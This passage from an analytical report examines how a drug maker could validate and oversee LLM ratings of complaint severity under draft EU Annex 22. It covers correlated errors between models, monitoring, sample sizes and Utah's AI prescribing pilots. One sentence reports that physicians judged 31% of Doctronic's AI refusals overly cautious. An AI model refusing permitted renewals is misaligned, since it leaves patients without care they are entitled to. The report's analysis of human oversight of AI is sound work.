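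Suppose the drug maker has a second LLM rate every complaint without seeing the first rating, and a person carefully reviews the complaints on which the models differ. Each model is wrong 3% of the time, there are four severity classes, and the reviewer still catches 70% of the errors. The table shows the results for unrelated errors and for two levels of correlation. The middle row combines Kohli's correlation with Kim and colleagues' 60%. The last row combines the 0.78 from the fact-checking study with the 87% of the time that models that failed on a question in the Colombian test chose the same wrong option.

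| Relationship between the models' errors | Errors hidden because both models chose the same wrong class | Complaints sent to a person | Total errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3 | 588 | 92 |
| Correlation 0.39; same wrong class 60% of the time | 74 | 403 | 142 |
| Correlation 0.78; same wrong class 87% of the time | 205 | 159 | 234 |

If the two models' errors were unrelated, the second model would catch almost as many errors as full review, which misses 90, and a person would read only 588 complaints. At a correlation of 0.39, about 25 times as many errors stay hidden. None of these correlations was measured on complaints, so the company would have to measure its own.

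The second model is still useful for choosing which complaints to review when the company doesn't have time to review them all. In the middle row, a person reviews 403 complaints in 94 hours and catches 158 errors. Full review catches 210 but takes 2,333 hours, before corrections.

The number of disagreements is a poor measure of success, however. It falls from 588 to 159 as the correlation rises, so a manager might think the models had improved when the check had become worse. The company can find the hidden errors only by having people classify a random sample of the complaints on which the models agree.

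Adding models may fall even further short of expectations on open-ended tasks such as finding a root cause. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that all the models failed together on such tasks 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the correlations between pairs. They almost never all failed on multiple-choice questions, partly because at least one of many models is likely to choose the right answer when there are few options.

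### Monitoring

In the sixth layer, software compares records from many cases, including ratings, guardrail alarms and reviewers' corrections, with the results from when the company approved the system. It alerts staff if performance changes, for example after the launch of a new product. The alert usually comes too late to prevent the first wrong ratings, and the software can miss faults that were present from the start or are rare. If the number of wrong-tablet reports rated "low" rises from two a year to four, a monthly chart is unlikely to show it.

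Breeden argues that monitoring should take priority over testing before use, because an LLM keeps producing new text that no such test could cover. This priority is hard to accept for a system that can injure patients, since the company would discover some faults only after they had caused injuries.

Breeden's advice on fallback plans is more useful here. A company should decide in advance when to disconnect the model, and have trained people ready to take over. The drug maker receives about 40 complaints per working day, which would take 13 hours to classify by hand, so it would need two people at short notice. They would need regular practice at classifying complaints without the model.

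### Explainability

The seventh layer covers how the model reached its answer. Software can estimate which words influenced a rating, or save the model's written reasoning. Bechmann and Albrechtsen also mention probes, which check inside the model for signs of a particular concept, such as a product recall.

These methods can help experts find a general fault. According to Pharmaceutical Online, draft *Annex 22* would have someone review the features that drive a model's decisions before the company approves the test results. At Bhandari's packaging site, such a review might have shown that high ratings depended on words like "sterile".

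Explanations are much weaker as a check on a single case. *EviDial* (2026) examined 87 judgements about depression by each of three models. Each model got 52 right, and all three were right on the same 42. Only eight of those 42 had enough evidence to support the answer, while another six had enough evidence but it supported the opposite answer. Requiring the models to quote decisive evidence before answering did not reduce the share of unsupported answers. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but a reviewer still has to decide whether it justifies the conclusion.

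### Which controls can replace a reviewer

A control can replace a reviewer for one part of the output if it compares that part with an independent record that contains the answer. For example, software can check that an email contains the batch number in the record, as a person would, but without mistakes caused by fatigue. The company has to test the software and keep the records accurate, but nobody needs to repeat the comparison by eye.

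| Part of the output | What software can compare it with | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Batch number | The email and the batch records | Resolve mismatches and emails that mention several batches |
| Quotation from a procedure | The current approved procedure | Judge whether the quotation is relevant |
| Format of the rating | The list of permitted classes | Nothing, as far as the format goes |
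| Severity class | No record of the right answer | Read the complaint and judge its severity |
| Rationale | No complete record; only the facts it cites | Look for omissions and unsupported conclusions |

Confidence scores, repeated runs and LLM judges do not provide such a record. They can help a company decide which complaints to review first, but a complaint that passes these checks may still have the wrong rating.

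In the running example, at a correlation of 0.39, 142 errors escape when a person reviews only the complaints on which the two models disagree, compared with 90 under full review. Disagreement flags about 75% of the errors, slightly more than the 70% that careful reviewers catch, but those reviewers then miss 30% of the flagged errors. Human reviewers, too, only estimate whether a rating is right, but they can phone the patient, while a second LLM reading the same email has no new evidence.

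The objection is still right in principle. If people classified a large enough sample of complaints without seeing the models' ratings, and the combined system let through no more errors than full review, the company would have good grounds to rely on that system where the law allows. Its justification would be the error rate measured on its own complaints, not the agreement between the models, and it would have to measure that rate again if either model changed.

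A company can sometimes replace part of a judgement with a comparison against a record. For example, the complaint form could ask for the letters and numbers stamped on the tablet, and software could compare them with the product's specification. If they differ, the complaint would go straight to urgent investigation, however the LLM rated it. The rule can only raise a rating, so a patient's typing mistake takes up some of an investigator's time but does not delay a serious case. If three-quarters of the patients who received the wrong tablet fill in this field, the rule would stop about three-quarters of the model's most dangerous errors. Someone would still have to read the other complaints.

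### The EMA workshop on guardrails

The European Medicines Agency asked experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 how much such controls can do. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of medicines inspectors, explained the workshop's purpose beforehand in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026). The drafters had to decide whether *Annex 22* should keep classifying models by whether their output varies, or instead consider a model's impact on product quality and patient safety and how companies can reduce the risk.

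EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain hallucinations, wrong recommendations and fabricated data. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, such as validation data, stress tests and failure analyses, and whether the experts could demonstrate that guardrails work. Finally, it asked what should happen when a guardrail fails, how a guardrail can stay effective when the model changes, and what risks arise when another company controls the guardrail.

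EMA asked what "level and form" of human oversight is still required with guardrails in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough, and whether guardrails could take so much effort that companies should not use LLMs for certain critical functions.

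According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), representatives of industry associations were due to lead all six topics. The European drug makers' federation EFPIA had three, including human oversight and the limits of risk-based controls. The Parenteral Drug Association had two, and ISPE had one. EMA had also invited academics and regulators, and each topic had time for questions. Still, the associations' members would benefit from looser rules, so their measurements deserve more weight than their opinions.

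EMA planned to broadcast the first day of the workshop and expected a report to follow, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, so there is no official summary of the experts' answers. Drapeau doubts that regulators would have organised two days on guardrails if they had no intention of reconsidering the exclusion of LLMs, but calls this a personal reading. Drapeau also expects a qualified person to remain involved in the final decision, whatever the annex permits.

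The published measurements suggest a partial answer to EMA's question about decisions closed to LLMs. The agency was particularly concerned about uses where faults are hard to detect and could seriously harm patients. One example is an incorrect "low" rating on a report of the wrong tablet, which confidence scores, repeated runs and a second model can all miss. The case for keeping a decision closed is strongest when there is no independent record to check the output against and the company would discover a mistake too late to prevent serious harm. A rule based on those conditions would fit the approach Cuddy described and would not need to exclude LLMs by name.

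## Reducing review in steps and returning to full review

Each output that a company reviews in full also tests the model. If the company records the results, it can later use them to justify checking less. To do that, it first has to know how well people did the work before it introduced the model, and then review enough cases that a good result is unlikely to be luck.

### The old process as the standard

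Clause 4.3 of draft *Annex 22*, headed "No decrease", would have companies set a model's acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. PIC/S points out in the same clause that a company then has to know how well the old process performed. Companies could treat the clause as a guide for LLMs in non-critical work.

To measure the old process, the drug maker can take 1,000 complaints that its staff classified before it had the model, and ask two experts to classify them again without seeing the original ratings. Suppose the staff got 20 wrong. That is 2%, or 200 errors a year. The model alone makes 300, so it fails. Full review lets 90 errors escape and passes easily. Reviewing the riskiest fifth of the complaints also passes, with 132 escaped errors, but reviewing a random fifth does not, with 258. (This applies the clause to the model and its reviewers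 together, which goes a little beyond its wording.)

The baseline is also uncertain, because 20 errors in 1,000 cases are consistent with a true rate from 1.3% to 3.1%. At 1.3%, the staff would have made only 130 errors a year, and targeted review would narrowly fail. The company should therefore measure the old process on more cases or require a comfortable margin.

After a year of full review, it is also debatable which process the company is replacing. If it is the fully reviewed process, in which 90 errors escape, almost any reduction in review fails the clause. The original manual process is the more sensible minimum standard, because otherwise a company would face a stricter standard for having reviewed carefully. But the company would still have to justify separately the 42 extra errors that escape under targeted review.

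A new process can also make fewer errors in total but more of the dangerous ones. If the staff made 200 errors, including 10 serious complaints rated too low, and the new process makes 130, including 20 such complaints, it is more accurate but less safe. Bechmann and Albrechtsen therefore want an LLM system to miss no more quality problems than the previous process did, and they consider a reduction in unnecessary investigations an additional benefit.

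### How many clean cases a company needs

If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, this chance falls just below 5% at 299 outputs. A company that finds no errors in 299 random outputs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

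This assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the bound is higher:

**Upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ (n × d)**

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed if reviewers catch every error | Clean cases needed if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 142 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

A clean record could mean that the model made no errors or that the reviewers were not paying attention. If they skimmed and caught only 40% of errors, 299 clean cases would show only that the error rate is below about 2.5%. The company therefore needs to measure the reviewers' detection rate, for example by planting errors, before it can interpret the record.

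The company also has to fix the sample size in advance. If it restarted the count after every error and relaxed the review as soon as it reached 299 cases in a row without an error, a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run after about 1,900 complaints on average, or ten weeks at this company. Draft *Annex 22* would help prevent this by requiring companies to approve a test plan beforehand and record how many times they had used each set of test data.

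To show an error rate below 1%, a plan that allows one error needs 473 cases, compared with 299 for a plan that allows none, assuming reviewers catch every error. A model like the one in the running example, which is wrong 3% of the time, would make about nine errors in 299 complaints and would almost certainly fail both tests.

The company might still be able to relax the review of the 8,000 complaints outside the riskiest fifth, where the error rate is 0.75%. Again assuming perfect reviewers, it could show that the rate is below 2% by checking 600 of these complaints and finding no more than six errors. With a true error rate of 0.75%, the model would pass this test about five times in six. Because 1% is closer to the true rate, the company would need to check about 9,000 complaints for a similar chance of showing that the rate is below 1%, which is more than this group produces in a year.

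### Severe and rare cases

Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 complaints each year report a wrong tablet. A random sample of 299 would include one or two of them on average, but 22% of such samples would include none. Reviewers could therefore find no errors in the sample even if the model rated every report of a wrong tablet "low".

Draft *Annex 22* would address this problem by having companies divide the possible inputs into subgroups by relevant characteristics, such as site, product or severity of defect. A company could set different acceptance criteria for each subgroup. The test data would have to include every subgroup, with enough cases in each to calculate the results "with adequate statistical confidence".

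To show that the model under-rates fewer than 1% of wrong-tablet reports, the drug maker needs 299 such reports, all rated correctly. At 50 a year, collecting them would take six years. It could also search its archives or ask sister companies for their reports. If it finds 60 and the model rates them all correctly, the miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. At that rate, the model would put two or three patients' reports in the slow queue each year.

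Staff could also write artificial reports to find weaknesses, but people who know what they are testing may describe the problem more clearly than a confused patient would. PIC/S advises against using generative AI to produce test data and would require a full justification for doing so.

Until the company has enough of these cases, it has little basis for relaxing the review of "low" ratings, because any of them might involve a wrong tablet.

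### Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from state rules. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot approved in October 2026 as the first of its kind. In the pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health assesses patients with acne and prescribes from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

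The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement runs for 12 months from the day Nolla makes the system available, and the state does not endorse the product. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its proposal and cannot change the protocol without the state's signature. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm that the system's output causes. The sections on scope and safeguards refer to "artificial intelligence technology" without saying whether it is an LLM, but the arithmetic is the same for any kind of model.

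If each patient counts as one case and the physicians find no errors, the first two stages give these upper bounds:

| Clean record after | If physicians catch every error | If they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 3% | 4.2% |
| 500 patients | 0.6% | 0.85% |

The first stage can therefore rule out only a fairly bad system. At an error rate of 4.2%, about 17 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician saw it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream if the physician reviews the case within days and can contact the patient, but it would be reckless for a drug whose first dose can cause serious harm.

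The middle stage, reviewing every case after the decision, is a good idea that other companies could copy. It produces as much evidence as reviewing every case beforehand, and patients no longer have to wait. It protects patients less, so it suits decisions that a company can still reverse after a few days.

The final bound applies only if the system and its patient population stay the same over all 500 cases. If Nolla changed the model after the 300th patient, only 200 cases would come from the new version, and a clean record would give a bound of 1.5%, or 2.1% after allowing for errors that physicians miss.

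The pilot appears to be under way, since KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the system as already prescribing for some patients. Utah approved several health pilots at about the same time. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new ones could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

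### The earlier pilot for renewing prescriptions

Utah's first pilot of this type began about nine months earlier with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has signatures from October 2025, even though it is titled a draft. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with generative AI, and its proposal includes an LLM judge that reviews every conversation.

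| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New prescriptions for acne | Renewals of about 190 drugs |
| Physician reviews every case before it takes effect | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later review | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Upper bound after a clean first stage, if physicians catch 70% | 4.2% | 1.7% |
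| Upper bound after two clean stages, if physicians catch 70% | 0.85% | 0.34% |

Doctronic's larger sample is reasonable because its list includes blood thinners and heart drugs. Renewals would otherwise seem to need a smaller sample than Nolla's system, which makes the first choice of treatment, because a renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already chosen.

The first stage's 250 patients are a small sample for about 190 drugs, at little more than one patient per drug. If ten of the patients took blood thinners and the physicians found no errors in their renewals, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The signed agreement counts the 250 patients across all drugs. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That rule would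 give much better evidence on the dangerous classes.

#### What the first results show

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, but Doctronic's own physicians agreed with only 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

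The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician seems to have reviewed only cases that the first had not approved. The second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A fair test would also send some of the approved renewals to a second physician who doesn't know what the first decided.

However, disagreement does not necessarily indicate an error. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, State of Utah officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. They had also started an independent evaluation. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but considered it too early for firm conclusions.

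The agreement lists benchmarks, including the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks, so it is unclear whether 91% would allow Doctronic to move to the second stage. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials told the licensing board that Doctronic must first demonstrate "consistent safety". This requirement is better than advancing automatically after 250 patients, but a numerical threshold set in advance would be harder to adjust once the results are in. About seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first stage.

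There is also no good baseline. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent test results, and that national data on the depth of these reviews are limited. The AI might do better than this, but Utah can't apply a no-decrease rule without a measured error rate for ordinary renewals.

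Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals to be overly cautious, and a founder of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it did, about 9% of all requests would change from refusals to approvals. The agreement rate for approvals doesn't cover these borderline cases because the AI had refused them. Physicians should review approvals for every newly approved type of case before they take effect, even if the rest of the pilot has moved to a stage with less review.

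#### Cases that always go to a person

The May memorandum proposed separate rules for the riskiest drugs. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Its system would ask patients about bleeding, recent operations and other medicines before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and would refer them to a physician after any worrying answer. These patients would also have to see a physician at about day 90 and then twice a year. The slides list one drug as removed.

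Such rules apply at every stage of a pilot. In a third Utah pilot, Legion's chatbot renews some psychiatric prescriptions, and it must also refer any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". If that means working hours, the wait could be three days, which is too long for someone at risk of suicide.

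### Review by exception in batch records

Drug makers already have a precedent for letting routine records pass without a person reading every line. A batch record documents how a company made one batch of a drug. If the record is on paper, reviewers check the weights, times, temperatures and signatures on every page. If it is electronic, software can compare each entry with the approved limits and list the exceptions, such as a value out of range, a skipped step, a late entry or a manual override. The reviewer concentrates on the list, and the quality unit still decides whether to release the batch.

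The company has to validate this arrangement before relying on it. It must show that:

- the limits in the system match the approved manufacturing instructions;
- the software flags every type of exception, which testers check by deliberately entering bad values;
- the instruments that supply the data are calibrated, and the data reach the record unchanged;
- nobody can bypass a check or alter an entry without leaving a trace;
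- the exception report is complete.

Testers can cover these rules thoroughly because there is a finite number of them. If the permitted mixing temperature is 60 to 65°C, they can enter 59.9 and 65.1 and see whether the software reacts.

An LLM's severity ratings have no such limits. A company can validate a flag on them only statistically, with the sample sizes given above.

The difference would matter even within a batch record. Fixed limits can check the numbers, so an LLM would be most useful for the comments that operators type in. "Mixer sounded rough, restarted" may describe a trivial interruption or a failing bearing shedding metal into the product. Validating the temperature limits doesn't show how well a model reads such comments.

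### What should bring full review back

Before reducing review, a company should decide what would trigger a return to full review, because people may resist that return once staffing plans depend on reduced review. Draft *Annex 22* would require companies to assess whether any change to the model, the system or the process calls for a new test, and to justify fully any decision not to retest. It does not require full review in the meantime, but returning to full review is the safer default because the evidence for reducing it concerned the system before the change.

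| Trigger | What returns to full review | What allows the company to reduce it again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, prompt or guardrail | All outputs of the changed system | A repeat of the original test and a new sample of live cases |
| New site, product, language or use | Cases from the new source | A separate sample from that source |
| Input drift, a change in the kind of cases coming in | Cases unlike those in the test | New test cases of that kind |
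| A serious error that took effect | All cases in which the same error could occur, including past ones | A known cause, a correction and a test of the correction |

**New versions.** The company can save work by running its old test complaints through both the old and new versions. If 15 of 1,000 ratings change, experts need to review only those 15 to judge whether the new version is better or worse on that set. Live complaints still need a new sample, because the test set becomes outdated and the vendor may have trained the new version on similar material. These checks depend on the company knowing about the change. Drapeau points out that a vendor may also change the hidden instructions or safety filters, and the customer may not see it. A company without a contractual right to notice can rerun a fixed set of complaints every day and investigate if the ratings shift.

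**New sites and uses.** Bechmann and Albrechtsen propose that a company check whether each new site or process falls within the model's intended use, including whether the model handles the language used there. Bhandari's client added this check after its tool misjudged the packaging site.

**Drift.** Suppose the drug maker launches an inhaler, and complaints about it grow to 15% of the total. If the model is wrong about 10% of these and still wrong about 3% of the rest, the overall error rate rises only to about 4%. A rise that small would be hard to detect in a general sample, but a count of complaints by product would show the inhaler complaints in the first week. The company can then review every inhaler complaint and leave its review of other complaints unchanged.

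If the model misses even one report of a wrong tablet, the company should return to full review of "low" ratings until it knows the cause, because the next such error could kill someone. It should also recheck the "low" ratings that have already taken effect, since the same fault may have affected earlier patients. A single miss doesn't prove that the model has become worse. If the company accepted a miss rate of up to 5%, it should expect two or three misses a year.

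Utah's agreement with Doctronic is weaker here. Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of, and the state can demand a plan or end the pilot at any time, but no event automatically sends the pilot back to an earlier stage. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, saying physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They will no longer do so in the third stage, so the state should agree on the triggers before then.

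Returning to full review also requires more reviewers. Carefully reviewing every complaint takes about nine and a half hours a day, compared with about two for the targeted fifth. Without qualified reviewers in reserve, the company will be tempted to find reasons to ignore the trigger.

### What a small weekly sample can detect

Some triggers, such as a new version, are events that somebody can notice. A gradual rise in the error rate may show up only in the sample of routine cases, and small samples detect it poorly. Suppose the drug maker checks 20 random complaints a week and reviewers notice every error. If the error rate is still 3%, as it was when the company approved the model, the sample will contain at least one error in 46% of weeks. One error in a week is therefore normal. If the rate has risen to 10%, the sample will contain at least one error in 88% of weeks, but reviewers will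 still find none in the other 12%.

The company could raise an alarm only when reviewers find three or more errors in a week. At the original error rate of 3%, this would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rose to 10%, the alarm would take about three weeks on average, and the model would make about 40 more errors than usual in that time. If reviewers caught only 70% of errors, the average delay would double to about six weeks, and the model would make more than 80 extra errors.

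Checking 100 complaints a week, with an alarm at eight errors, would detect the same rise in the first week about 79% of the time if reviewers caught every error. But 100 is more than half of the company's weekly complaints, so much of the saving would be lost. Keeping the weekly sample at 20 and adding up the results over several weeks requires less review and detects smaller changes, but takes longer.

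A different weakness of reviewing a fixed percentage of cases, as in Doctronic's third stage, is that the sample shrinks with volume. If the company processes 2,000 renewals in a month, a 5% sample contains 100 cases, and finding no errors gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate. With 200 renewals, the sample contains ten cases and the bound is 26%. A small company or a newly added drug would therefore get the least scrutiny per month when the state knows least about it. Setting a minimum number of cases for each important group would fix this, though it might mean reviewing every case in the smallest groups.
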